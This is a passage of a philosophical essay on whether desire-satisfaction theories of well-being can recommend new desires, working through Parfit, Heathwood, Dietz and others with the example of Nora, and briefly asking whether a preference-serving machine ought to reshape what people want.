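# Can a preference-based theory of value say what people should come to want? The philosophical dispute and its bearing on machines that learn human values

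## What preference-based theories of value claim

Preference-based theories of value hold that what is good for people is getting what they want. The best known is the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes for her, which includes her health but may include much else. "Desire" and "preference" both mean wanting something, but "preference" is more natural when a person compares options.

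The idea goes back at least to Plato, who gave a version of it to Callicles, Socrates' opponent in the *Gorgias*. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that whatever a man desires is what he, for his part, calls good. The idea's present standing owes a lot to economists, who adopted it for practical reasons. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences that people reveal by choosing. They could then rank a person's preferences and write down a "utility function" for her, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much she prefers it.

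### Wanting something and getting it

In the simplest form of the theory, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), getting what you want is good in itself for you, and not getting it is bad in itself for you. Nearly all the theory's defenders add that the more you want something, the more you gain by getting it and the more you lose by missing it.

In this literature, a desire is "satisfied" if the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied or ever learns of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed how odd this is with a now-standard example. You meet a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he later recovers without your knowing. On the standard definition, his recovery makes your life go better, which Parfit found implausible. A theorist can avoid this result by counting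 only the satisfactions a person is aware of, but Heathwood points out that this creates another problem. If your spouse has an affair and you never find out, the revised theory implies that the affair did you no harm, and many people think it did.

Preference-based theories usually count only basic desires, which are desires for a thing for its own sake, and exclude instrumental desires, which aim at a thing for what it leads to. Suppose a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has booked a skiing trip. If she has to cancel the trip and it then snows, she gets what she wanted, but it does her no good. A basic desire can still be sophisticated, such as a desire to hear a late Beethoven quartet. Heathwood thinks philosophers accept this restriction a little too easily. A father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card seems to gain something when they arrive, even if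 he wants them only as a means. A defender could answer that the father also has a basic desire for his son to do well, which the good marks satisfy.

"Wanting" can be understood in a thin or a rich sense. In the thin sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, so someone who goes to a dull committee meeting out of duty wants to attend it. In the rich sense, he wants only what genuinely attracts him. Heathwood (2019) uses this distinction in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* to answer the question in his title. The distinction matters because choices are evidence of wanting in the thin sense, while well-being looks much more closely tied to the rich one.

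### Adding up a life

A theory of well-being has to cover whole lives as well as moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a grim illustration of what goes wrong otherwise. A mother forbids her adolescent son to go to a nightclub, and he holds a gun to his own head, wanting at that moment to pull the trigger and get back at her. If only present desires counted, he would do best for himself by firing. So most versions look at all the desires in a life, and the most direct way to do that is to add them up:

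W = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ

W is the person's lifetime well-being. Each s is the strength of one of her basic desires, and the x beside it is +1 if the wanted thing happens and −1 if it does not. For example, a woman might want her daughter to recover from an illness (strength 8), to publish a novel (5) and to have a garden (2). If her daughter recovers and she gets the garden but never publishes the novel, W is 8 − 5 + 2 = 5.

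This simple arithmetic assumes that all strengths lie on one scale, but a single choice of tea over coffee shows only which of them a person prefers, not by how much. It also leaves out time. *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* argues that how long a person holds a desire, and its average strength over that time, should both affect how much its satisfaction is worth. The crudest method would be to multiply the two, but then a mild wish of strength 3 held for ten years outweighs a passion of strength 9 that lasts a day by more than a thousand to one, and it isn't obvious that this is right either. Desires can also change before the time they concern. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and finding, as the day approaches, that he now hates the idea. The old desire was long and strong, yet satisfying it seems to do him no good. R.M. Hare's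 answer was to count only desires about what happens at the time the person has them.

Another approach ranks whole lives by how much the person wants to lead them, instead of adding up satisfied desires. The two methods can give different results, since a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction. Someone might choose forty years of struggling with difficult books over forty years of easily pleased tastes, while knowing that the second life would contain more satisfied desires.

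The sum is the clearer place to start, though, for the question of what people should come to want. A new desire adds a term to the sum, but something a person does not want leaves it unchanged, whether or not she gets it.

### Well-being, goodness and reasons

People who say that value depends on preferences often fail to distinguish between claims about well-being, about what is good overall, and about what anyone has reason to do. A philosopher can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

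Well-being concerns what is good *for* someone. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but may or may not be good for the donor. The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being needs another premise to become a theory of what is good overall. One such premise is welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value. Many people would reject welfarism because they think that equality matters in itself, or that a beautiful painting has some value even in a world with nobody left to look at it.

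A parent may want her child to win an award for the child's sake or for her own. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, suggests that such desires differ in their "targets", meaning the person for whose sake one has them. A desire theorist could use this distinction to exclude much of what people want, and may be right to want, from the calculation of their own good.

The theory that a person has reason only to satisfy her desires is distinct from the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being. Heathwood describes an argument from the first to the second. A person always has some reason to do what is in her own interest, so if all her reasons come from her desires, her interest must consist in satisfying them. Someone who thinks a promise gives you a reason to keep it, whether or not you want to, will reject the premise that all reasons come from desires, but can still hold the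 desire-satisfaction theory on other grounds. A desire theorist about well-being may also grant that a man who wants to torture kittens benefits from getting his way, but deny that this benefit is any reason to let him.

### Why people find the theory attractive

The theory allows different things to be good for different people. If one woman wants a large family and another wants to be left alone with her telescope, neither has to show that her life meets someone else's standard. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* connects this with the democratic feeling that everyone's preferences count equally, that highbrows get no special standing, and that stock car racing is as good as poetry. The economist John Harsanyi turned the idea into a principle he called preference autonomy. He wrote in 1977 that the ultimate criterion for deciding what is good or bad for an individual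 can only be "his own wants and his own preferences".

The theory protects people less securely than it appears to from paternalism, in which others override their choices for their own good. The mother who takes the gun from her son overrides what he wants now, and the sum above comes out in favor of this because he has decades of other desires to satisfy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone can also believe that certain things are good for people whether they want them or not, and still believe that nobody may force those things on them. Ruling out interference requires a moral principle about interference, which a theory of well-being doesn't supply.

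The theory's deeper attraction is probably that it counts nothing as good for a person unless it appeals to her. The philosopher Peter Railton held that what is valuable for someone must connect with what he would find at least somewhat "compelling or attractive". It is hard to believe that things that bore a person, and always will, do her good. Friendship looks like a counterexample because we tend to think it good for everybody, but a desire theorist can reply that it looks universally good because almost everybody wants friends. Heathwood considers the rare person who truly has no interest in friendship, and thinks it at least as plausible that friendship would not benefit him as that it would. Railton's own principle is qualified, however, since it requires only that a person would find the thing attractive "at least if he were rational and aware". One of the main points in dispute is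 how much that does not actually appeal to a person could still count as good for her under this qualification.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. His classification became standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one. Hedonism makes well-being a matter of pleasure and pain. A famous objection to it is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you, for the rest of your life, the experience of writing a great novel or of anything else you liked. Most of us hesitate to plug in. A desire theorist can explain this by saying that you wanted to write the novel, not just to have the experience of writing it. Objective list theories name things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are good for people whether or not they want them, and so attract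 the charge of élitism. Hybrid theories try to answer that charge by holding that a worthwhile thing benefits a person only if she also enjoys or endorses it.

### Nora, cheesecake and conversation

Imagine a woman called Nora. She likes long walks, keeps a good garden and wants her sister to be well, and she mostly gets what she wants. She has never tasted cheesecake and never wanted to. She also has no interest in conversation. She isn't shy, and her lack of interest doesn't make her unhappy. She answers when people speak to her, then goes back to the garden.

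According to the formula, Nora is doing well. Cheesecake and conversation do not appear in her sum, so she loses nothing by going without them. Suppose a friend tells her that good conversation is one of the best things in life and that she ought to learn to want it. Can a desire theorist agree with the friend?

He can, but only to a limited extent. If Nora wants a promotion, and people who enjoy talking get promoted, then she has something to gain by coming to enjoy it. But conversation is then only a means to the promotion, as a course in accounting might be, and she would no longer have this reason to enjoy it if she could get promoted without talking to anyone. The friend meant that conversation was worth wanting for its own sake.

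Nora does not know what cheesecake tastes like, and one forkful might change her mind, though it might not. The philosopher James Griffin wrote of a similar case that "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", unless it was part of training his palate. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for why she doesn't want conversation, since she has encountered it all her life. To come to want it, she would have to change more about her life, including how she spends her evenings and whom she cares to see.

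The friend's advice also means something different under each claim about value. As a claim about reasons, it faces an immediate problem, at least if all reasons come from desires, because Nora has no desire for conversation that could give her a reason. As a claim about well-being, its status is less clear. If Nora wanted conversation and had plenty of it, she would have one more satisfied desire, which would raise her total. Desire theorists disagree about whether that higher total would benefit the woman now in the garden, who wants nothing of the kind.

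Engineers who build a machine to serve people's preferences face the same question. Suppose they infer a numerical score for what Nora wants from her choices, roughly as economists do, and build the machine to pursue it. Her record includes many walks, many declined invitations and no cheesecake. The declined invitations are some evidence that she does not care for company, but the missing cheesecake is hardly evidence of anything. The machine will arrange more walks. It may also be able to change what she wants, say by putting a slice of cheesecake in front of her, or by talking to her every evening until she begins to look forward to it. Her friend could defend the evening conversations by saying that conversation is good. Designers who have defined the machine's task as giving Nora what she wants cannot use that defense, but they still have to decide whether the machine should talk to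 her.

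## The objection that such theories cannot recommend anything because it is good

Nora's friend told her that good conversation is worth wanting for its own sake. Critics of preference-based theories think that the friend may be right, and that nobody who holds such a theory can agree with her. Their objection contains two arguments that are easy to run together. One concerns what makes conversation good:

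1. On the desire-satisfaction theory, conversation is good for a person because she wants it.
2. People who want conversation for its own sake want it because it is good, and they are often right about that.
3. Explanation runs in one direction. If her wanting conversation is what makes it good for her, its being good for her cannot also be what makes it worth wanting.
4. So the theory has the order of explanation backwards.

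The other concerns advice, and starts with somebody who lacks the desire:

5. On the theory, nothing about conversation makes it good for a person apart from her desire for it.
6. Nora has no desire for conversation.
7. So, on the theory, nothing about conversation itself gives Nora a reason to start wanting it.
8. But conversation does give her such a reason, so the theory leaves something out.

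A person can accept either argument without the other. Someone might accept the theory's account of why conversation is good for those who want it, and still be troubled that the theory has so little to offer Nora. Someone else might think that Nora is fine in her garden, but that her sister loves conversation because it is good.

### Which comes first

The argument about explanation resembles one in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro picks the first answer. He then can't define the pious as whatever the gods love, since their love depends on its already being pious. The critic's argument replaces the gods' love with a person's desires, and piety with her own good.

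Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, considers a man who would want very much to learn French if he fully understood how it would change his life. Scanlon agrees that the man probably has a reason to learn it, and that it would probably be good for him. But he argues that the reason comes from the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French. The desire is only what full awareness of those benefits would produce, and Scanlon concludes that "the fact of desire itself seems to play no role". He thinks much the same about the desires people actually have. When someone acts on a desire, he generally sees his reason as whatever makes the thing seem desirable to him, and hardly ever as the fact that he desires it. Joseph Raz holds a similar view, and once called wants "very peculiar reasons".

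Writing in Philosophy Now, Michael Philips makes the same argument against theories that count only rational preferences. He thinks philosophers add the word "rational" because they notice that some preferences are for the wrong things, such as a preference for pain over pleasure. But if preferences can be for the right or wrong things, some things must already be better than others. Philips denies that this commits him to absolute values. On his view, a creature's good depends on how well the world fits its nature, so what is good for a shark may not be good for an ant.

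The argument does not count against economists' utility functions, at least as Scanlon understands them. A theory of rational choice can treat a preference as a person's conclusion about which option is more desirable, and derive from it what she should choose. The theory need not assume that her reasoning started from her preferences. The objection applies only if someone treats the resulting number as a measure of how well off she is.

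How much the argument proves depends on the second half of premise 2. A desire theorist can accept that Nora's sister thinks conversation is good and wants it partly for that reason, but deny that she is right. The critic therefore has to show that conversation would be worth wanting even if nobody wanted it. People's belief that it would be is some evidence, but doesn't settle the question.

### What Nora could have reason to want

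Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, gives the most careful version of the argument about advice. His target is the theory that all reasons for wanting and acting come from desires, rather than the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being. He points out that a reason for having a desire may come either from facts about the thing wanted or from facts about the state of wanting it. Each sort of fact may matter in itself or because of its effects. In Nora's case, that gives her friend four things to tell her:

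| | In itself | Because of its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about conversation | Conversation is worth having. | People who talk get promoted. |
| Facts about wanting conversation | It is good to be someone who wants company. | Others can tell when you are only being polite. |

Someone who thinks all reasons come from desires can accept both entries on the right, as long as Nora wants to be promoted and wants others to feel welcome. He would have to turn the lower-left entry into the claim that Nora wants to want conversation. Parfit thinks this fails too, because wanting to have a desire is no reason for wanting to have it.

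The friend meant the entry at the upper left, and Parfit argues that a desire-based theory of reasons cannot allow it. On such a theory, only a desire could give Nora a reason to want conversation. If the reason came from some other desire, conversation would be worth wanting only because it helped satisfy that desire. If the reason came from the desire for conversation itself, that desire would have to give her a reason to have that same desire, which makes no sense.

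Parfit's own examples are about pain, which makes them harder to dismiss. In one, a man chooses agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain now, and his preference would survive informed deliberation. If all reasons come from present desires, he has no reason to choose differently. Parfit adds that every chain of such reasons must end in a desire that the person has no reason to have, and so these theories are "built on sand". David Hume traced a man's reasons for exercising back to health, and from health to the avoidance of pain, and wrote that something must be "desirable on its own account". Parfit observes that Hume, on his own theory, should have written "desired".

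Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* includes several arguments on the other side. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a reason must be something people can sometimes act on, so it must be able to explain what they do. Suppose Nora learns everything about conversation, imagines it vividly, reasons without error, and would still rather stake her beans. Williams would doubt that she has any reason to want conversation. A critic could answer that she is failing to respond to a reason she has, just as the man who chooses agony is. That answer is convincing about agony but much less so about conversation, and the critic cannot assume that the two are alike.

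Parfit's argument also doesn't automatically apply to theories of well-being. Heathwood is attracted to a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, yet is inclined to accept that reasons come from what is valuable and never from desires. Explaining how he can hold both views requires a more exact account of what the theory counts as good.

### The desired thing, or the desire and the thing together

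Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, distinguishes two meanings of "getting what you want is good for you". ("Prudential value" is another name for well-being.) Suppose that Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the object view, the meeting itself is good for her, and her desire makes it good. On the combination view, or "combo view", the good thing is the combination of her wanting to meet Shatner and her meeting him.

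The two views give the same totals. If Nora came to want conversation with a strength of 4 and got it, her total would rise by 4 on either view. But the views differ on what the good thing is and why it is good, so what her friend can say depends on which view the friend accepts.

On the object view, conversation would become good for Nora if she came to want it. For now it has no value for her, and the friend can't point to anything in it that she is missing. On the combination view, the friend can point to the combination of wanting conversation and having it, which would be good for Nora whatever she thinks of the idea now. Heathwood understands desire satisfaction in this way, which is how he reconciles his two views. He argues that a person's reason to act comes from a future state in which she will both want something and have it. The desire is part of that state but isn't the source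 of the reason. He compares this to knowledge. If knowledge is good for us, we have reason to acquire it, and we can know only what is true, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make things true. So Nora could have a reason to bring about a life in which she wants conversation and has it, even if she has no desire for such a life now.

This answers the argument about advice, but it changes the advice. The friend was recommending conversation itself, whereas Heathwood can recommend to Nora only a satisfied desire, which happens to be a desire for conversation. On this view, any other desire that was as strong and as reliably satisfied would do her as much good, even a desire to count the tiles on the roof.

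Van Weelden has a different objection to the combination view, which implies that the combined state of wanting to meet Shatner and meeting him is good for Evangeline even if she is indifferent to that state as a whole. She cares about meeting Shatner, and may never have thought about the combination. The theory then looks like an objective list with one item, desire satisfaction, and Van Weelden relays a reviewer's question about why the list should stop at one. He prefers the object view because it preserves the idea that people make things good for themselves by caring about them.

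That complaint seems less damaging than it sounds. If Nora came to want conversation and had it, she would be enjoying something that appealed to her, whether or not she cared about the combined state of wanting it and having it. The combination view still allows different things to be good for different people, but it gives up the claim that a thing can be good for a person only if she cares about that very thing.

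Neither view answers the argument about explanation. Nora's sister thinks that she wants conversation because it is good. On the object view, she is mistaken, and conversation is good because she wants it. On the combination view, she credits conversation with a value that belongs only to the whole it is part of.

### Cheesecake and conversation

Both arguments are much weaker when applied to food. Heathwood imagines himself in an ice cream shop, in the mood for chocolate rather than vanilla. Almost nobody thinks that chocolate tastes objectively better and that people who prefer vanilla have missed this. He explains that he has reason to choose chocolate because he will enjoy it more, and that enjoying an experience means having it while wanting to be having it. He points out that the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard is horrible to some people and doesn't bother others. If the unpleasantness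 were in the sound itself, one of these groups would have to be mistaken, which is hard to believe. Perfume can also become sickening after a while even if the smell stays the same.

Cheesecake fits this pattern. A man who loves it may be able to say why, perhaps because it is slightly sour. But if the same sourness puts Nora off, she has made no mistake, and she loses nothing by not eating it. A response-based account of such goods is natural. On that account, a thing is good for a person because of how she responds to it.

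Some conversation is like this too, such as puns, which people either like or don't. But suppose Nora's sister spends a long evening explaining why she left her husband, and Nora comes to understand something about her sister that she has had wrong for years. Nora might enjoy the evening, but her enjoyment would not make her understanding correct or give her sister company. Understanding and company seem to be things that conversation offers and that enjoying it does not create.

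Wanting still matters here, as Scanlon's discussion of friendship shows. He describes a misanthrope to whom other people are devoted although he cares nothing for them. The man may get some of the useful things that friends provide, such as help, but he can't get what is good in friendship itself, because he does not stand in that relation to anyone. So friendship benefits a person in this way only if the person cares about it. But Scanlon denies that the benefit consists merely in achieving something the person cares about, because he thinks that standing in this relation to others is itself good. The same could be true of conversation. When Nora answers politely and goes back to the garden, she picks up news and directions, but she would have to take an interest to get much more. Her interest could be necessary for that further benefit without being what made the conversation good.

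One way to test the contrast is to imagine a drug that replaces one desire with another that is equally strong and equally well satisfied. If a woman's taste for cheesecake becomes a taste for trifle, she seems no worse off. If her interest in conversation becomes an interest in crosswords, her total desire satisfaction is still unchanged, but it is hard to believe that she has lost nothing.

A desire theorist can plausibly reply that most people also want to understand others and to have company, so a woman who lost her interest in conversation would probably have those desires frustrated. If the drug removed those desires too, and left her perfectly content with her crosswords, it is less obvious that anything bad has happened *to her*. Some people will feel that her loss is now complete, and others that there is no longer any loss, and the example doesn't show which of them is right.

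The desire-satisfaction theory is meant to cover all of well-being, so a single good like conversation would refute it if that good is worth wanting because it is already good, even if the theory is right about cheesecake. But the cheesecake example also shows that critics can't rely on a general principle that things must be good before they are worth wanting, so they have to make the case for conversation in particular.

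### Two first answers

A desire theorist can reply to the argument about explanation by distinguishing what makes a thing good from what a person thinks about when she acts. Van Weelden draws here on Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who argued that a person's own desires usually work in the background of her deliberation. In an example from Mark Schroeder, Ronnie likes to dance, and there will be dancing at a party. The dancing attracts him, and he doesn't have to think about his desire to dance, although that desire explains why the dancing is a reason for him to go. In the same way, Nora's sister can think only about the conversation, while her desire for it explains why it is good for her.

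Scanlon's own lecture gives this reply some support. He argues that the idea of well-being plays very little part in how a sensible person thinks about her own life. If someone asks why you listen to music, you say that you enjoy it, and it would be strange to add that a life with enjoyment in it is a better life. Rodogno (2007), in *On the Importance of Well-being*, attributes this claim to Raz as well. If the claim is right, people seldom act on the thought of their own well-being, whatever well-being consists in, so the fact that they seldom act on the thought of satisfying their desires is no special objection to the desire theory.

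This reply explains how the sister can want conversation without thinking about her own desires, but it does not make her right about conversation. If she believes that conversation would be worth wanting even for someone who didn't yet want it, her belief is false according to the theory. The reply also does not help with Nora's case, because she has no desire for conversation, even in the background.

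A desire theorist can recommend new desires to Nora as means to satisfying her old ones, as in the case of the promotion. Parfit accepts that a desire-based theory of reasons allows this, and gives an example that shows how odd it can be. A power-hungry businessman is lying in the sun and says he is doing it for enjoyment. This is baffling until he explains that his doctor has told him to learn to relax, because otherwise poor health will get in the way of his pursuit of wealth and power.

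Recommendations like this can go further than the example suggests, because old desires needn't be selfish or shallow. Nora wants her sister to be well. Suppose her sister is lonely and can tell when Nora is only being polite. Then it won't be enough for Nora to sit through conversations as a favor. She has to become interested in them for their own sake. So a desire theorist can advise her to acquire a new basic desire for the sake of her sister's well-being, which she already cares about a great deal. This covers much of what friends and parents have in mind when they tell people to take an interest in something.

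But the advice depends on an old desire that could have been different, and on there being no easier way to satisfy it. If the sister moves to a town full of people who love to talk, Nora will lose her reason to become interested in conversation, though her friend will think she still has one.

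## The replies that count satisfied desires or existing desires

A desire theorist can tell Nora that coming to love conversation would itself benefit her, provided she had plenty of it, even if the talking didn't help her get anything she wants now. This reply doesn't depend on the lonely sister.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, uses the term "proactive" for the view that a person can benefit from gaining a new desire that is satisfied. On the reactive view, she can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires she already has. The political theorist Brian Barry drew the distinction in 1989 and summarized the reactive view: "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires." The formula that adds up the satisfied desires in a life fits the proactive view, because it counts them regardless of how or when they began.

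### In favor of new desires

The cheesecake example fits the proactive view well. If you introduce a friend to a dish or a hobby that she comes to love, you seem to have done her some good, a point that Dietz takes from Heathwood. A reactive theorist can reply that the friend already had a general desire for nice food, and that you satisfied it. That is probably true of most friends. But suppose a man has always thought of eating as refueling, and at fifty he comes to love Sichuan cooking after his sister-in-law introduces him to it. He seems to have gained something too, and he had no general desire for nice food beforehand.

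The reactive view also has difficulty with people who care about very little. Suppose a man wants only to be warm and fed, and is both. He has everything he wants, yet most of us would think his life lacks a great deal. The proactive theorist can explain this by saying that his life contains few satisfied desires.

Dietz's argument about death seems to me harder to answer than either of these, if we accept the usual view that death is bad because of what it takes away. A carefree nineteen-year-old may hardly have thought past the summer. Most of what would make his next sixty years good for him depends on desires he doesn't have yet, such as for a particular job or the company of children not yet born. On the reactive view, death deprives him of none of this. The same goes for a newborn, and for someone so heartbroken that she has stopped wanting a future.

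An advertisement that leaves a poor child longing for a pony seems to harm the child. If a new desire can make someone worse off when it is unsatisfied, it is also odd to say that it can't make her better off when it is satisfied.

### What else the sum favors

But the same arithmetic also favors getting rid of desires that are hard to satisfy. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that people who accept a desire-based theory of value must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and even to abandon their attachments and loyalties, whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. He called such people "bare persons". A bare person would give up her marriage or her politics for alternatives that promised more satisfaction. She might insist that any change survive her own reflection, but the formula doesn't require this.

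Arneson's *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006) discusses a pill that replaces a person's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. The essay opens with Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, whose life revolves around his love for Catherine long after she has died. Nothing can now satisfy that love. If a pill made Heathcliff care about the price of wool instead, he would have far more of what he wanted, and the formula implies that he should take the pill.

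Cheap tastes of this kind do well in the sum even when they are weak. If a desire has strength *s* and a probability *p* of being satisfied, its expected contribution is

*sp* − *s*(1 − *p*) = *s*(2*p* − 1)

which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. So unless the pursuit brings satisfactions of its own, a person does better to lose any ambition that is more likely to fail than to succeed. And the more she cares about it, the more she gains by losing it. The threshold of one half depends on the assumption that missing something is as bad as getting it is good, but any version of the theory that counts frustration as bad will have some threshold.

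*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), gives an example in which you keep your old desires. Someone injects you with an addictive drug whose only effect is that you wake each morning with a strong desire for more of it. You have a lifetime's supply, so you satisfy the desire at once. If each morning's desire has a strength of 8 and you live another forty years, the drug adds 8 × 14,600, or 116,800, to your total. The total for the woman whose daughter recovered, and who had her garden but never published her novel, was 5.

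Parfit thought it implausible that the injection would benefit you. A desire theorist can agree if he counts only wanting in the rich sense, since you might crave the drug every morning without finding it attractive. We could change the example so that you do look forward to it, but then the drug begins to resemble coffee, and it is less clear that anything has gone wrong. Alternatively, the theorist can go by your preferences between whole lives, and you would presumably prefer a life without the addiction. This reply works because Parfit's drug doesn't change your general outlook. Arneson's pill might change it, and the person who had taken it would then prefer his new life as a whole.

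*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, a machine with which neuroscientists can alter a person's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. Nozick's experience machine fits a simulated world to a person's desires, whereas this one fits her desires to the real world. Afterwards nothing frustrates her, and since she never wants anything to be different, she sinks into lethargy. Every x in her formula is now +1. Entering the machine seems clearly bad for her, but the proactive view implies that it would be very good.

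The essay arrives at the machine by asking which desires should decide whether a change of desire is good. If we use the desires a person has before the change, almost any change looks like a mistake. Someone who wants coffee in the mornings is less likely to have it if she loses that desire, which is a loss judged by her current desires. Even a grown man's no longer wanting to be an astronaut looks like a mistake. If we instead use the desires a person has after the change, any new desire favors itself. A woman could come to want to go to Mars or to take up woodworking, and either desire would count in its own favor. The natural way to break the tie is to choose woodworking, because she can do it. But if desires are better for being easier to satisfy, the best are those the world has already satisfied, which are the only desires the machine supplies.

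One might reply that a change of desire is reasonable only if it makes a person's desires more coherent. She would then have no reason to enter the machine, since the desires it would give her do not develop from the ones she has. *The Desire Machine* raises several objections. A person with no desires at all has a perfectly coherent set. An adult's desires are not just a more coherent version of those he had at five, yet growing up was not irrational. And even if coherence could explain why nobody should enter the machine, a life spent entirely inside it would still count as better than one spent outside. The essay proposes counting a satisfied desire for more when its object merits being desired, which means giving up the idea that wanting something is enough to make it good.

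Some of our horror at the machine is moral, and we should set that part aside. If Nora's sister fell ill, Nora would now want her to be ill, and we can easily confuse our disgust at that with a judgment about how well off Nora is. A milder machine would change only her desires about her own life and leave her concern for other people intact. Epictetus recommended something close to this when he advised people to want things to happen as they do happen. I think the milder machine is still disturbing, but it is no longer obvious that Nora would be badly off after using it.

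### Accepting these results

Arneson argues that the discomfort people feel about such cases presupposes objective value. If a marriage were better than daytime television only because somebody wanted it, then giving up the marriage for television and getting more satisfaction as a result should bother us no more than changing toothpaste. If it does bother us, we must believe that the marriage was worth more.

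That seems right about some of the discomfort. But suppose a pill would make a father stop loving his own daughter and love the neighbors' daughter instead. The neighbors' daughter is just as lovable and lives nearer, so he would see more of her. What he wants would be no less valuable than before, yet the exchange is appalling. Arneson could answer that loyalty to one's own child also has objective value. Perhaps it does, but a reactive theorist can explain at least part of our reaction without that claim, because the father already wants to be with the daughter he has.

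Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, accepts much of what troubles the critics. He discusses Rawls's example of a man whose only aim is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Heathwood agrees that this life lacks excellence, but denies that this makes it bad *for the man*. We evaluate lives for virtue, dignity and achievement as well as for well-being. A life can rate poorly on the first three and still go very well for the person living it, and making the grass counter stop might even harm him.

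Heathwood treats cultivated tastes in the same way. He imagines enjoying the piped music in a dentist's waiting room while his twin, beside him, enjoys Mozart on headphones. If their desires are equally strong, he can see no reason to call himself worse off. Over a whole life, the twin may well be better off, because Mozart is less likely to bore him and may arouse stronger desires. But Heathwood grants that someone who will never be able to afford concerts and fancy dinners is probably better off keeping his cheap tastes.

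It also doesn't matter to him where a desire came from. If a late-night infomercial makes you want a vacuum device that cuts hair, you may well have lost interest by the time it arrives, and then it does you no good. But if you are glad to see it and go on liking it, he says you have benefited. He doesn't discuss Parfit's drug in this paper, and he thinks the simple theory he defends is probably false anyway, because of cases like the stranger who recovers without your knowing.

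This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the grass counter must be miserable or deprived. I find it less convincing as an account of what people think when they refuse the pill. A father who would not give it to his daughter would say he was refusing for her sake. On Heathwood's account, he is giving up some of her well-being so that her life will have more achievement or dignity. That's coherent, and Heathwood points out that we do want such things for those we love, but few fathers would describe their refusal that way. Also, on this account, if conversation is valuable because it makes a life more excellent, Nora's friend can recommend it to her as good, but not yet as good for her.

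### Counting only the desires a person already has

Barry thought Rawls had misread the theory. Rawls assumed that if satisfying desires is valuable, people should have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry took the theory to mean that it is good for people to get what they actually want. A person who believes this has no reason to become a bare person, because she gains nothing by replacing her desires with different ones.

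An example from the philosopher Christoph Fehige makes this attractive. Suppose we paint the tree closest to the Sydney Opera House red, then give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. We hardly seem to have done her a favor. Dietz suggests that we may see this as cheating. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so it would be absurd to make a belief true by changing the world to suit it. With desires, the world is supposed to fit the desire, so changing a desire to suit the world may be equally backwards.

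Connie Rosati offers another motive: she holds that what is good for a person must suit her. Hypnosis or brain surgery could make someone care about nearly anything, but Rosati says that the person would then have "been made to fit" what she now cares about. Those things might remain as alien to her as ever. People who like desire theories because those theories leave each person's good up to her have some reason to agree.

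Fehige's own theory, antifrustrationism, goes further than Barry's slogan. On his view, a frustrated desire is bad for a person, but a satisfied one is never good for her in itself and merely avoids something bad. Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which each new desire is recorded as a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. Kate gains nothing from the pill because satisfying her new desire only cancels the debit it created.

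An example shows how these views differ. Suppose Nora wants to become a chess master. Her desire has a strength of 10, and she has a 40% chance of succeeding. She could carry on as she is. She could take a pill that replaces this ambition with a desire of strength 6 to count blades of grass, which she will certainly satisfy. She would then stop practicing, so she would certainly not become a master. Or she could keep the ambition and try cheesecake, for which she will acquire a desire of strength 3 that she can always satisfy.

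| What Nora does | All satisfactions and frustrations | Frustrations only | Her present desire only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her chess ambition | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Swaps it for grass-counting | +6 | 0 | −10 |
| Keeps chess and adds cheesecake | +1 | −6 | −2 |

The numbers are expected values. If she keeps chess, for example, she has a 40% chance of +10 and a 60% chance of −10, or −2 overall. The column for all satisfactions and frustrations gives the proactive sum, and it is the only one in which adding cheesecake makes things better. But it also puts grass-counting five points above cheesecake, and cheesecake would do better than the pill only if her taste for it were stronger than 8. Under antifrustrationism, adding cheesecake makes no difference, and the pill is still better. Judging by her present desire supports keeping chess but gives her no reason to visit the bakery.

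A defender of the sum could fairly object that the table leaves out the satisfactions of playing chess. If those added 9, keeping the ambition would be worth 7, more than the 6 for counting grass. But the problem would return if we supposed a stronger desire to count grass.

One could also combine the columns by judging first by present desires and using the proactive sum only to break ties. Nora would then keep her chess and try the cheesecake, as most people would surely advise. But this rule also favors Parfit's drug and Kate's pill, since neither has to displace anything. It would also forbid giving up even a small satisfaction of a present desire for a much larger satisfaction of a new one, so the boy who wants to be an astronaut would have to avoid any new interest that interfered with that desire.

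### Hypnosis and *The Song of Roland*

Applying the reactive view to a single choice, as the table does, is fairly easy, but Dietz argues that nobody has turned it into a general theory of well-being without serious drawbacks. He proposes two principles that any such theory should respect, and he thinks even people attracted to the reactive view should accept them.

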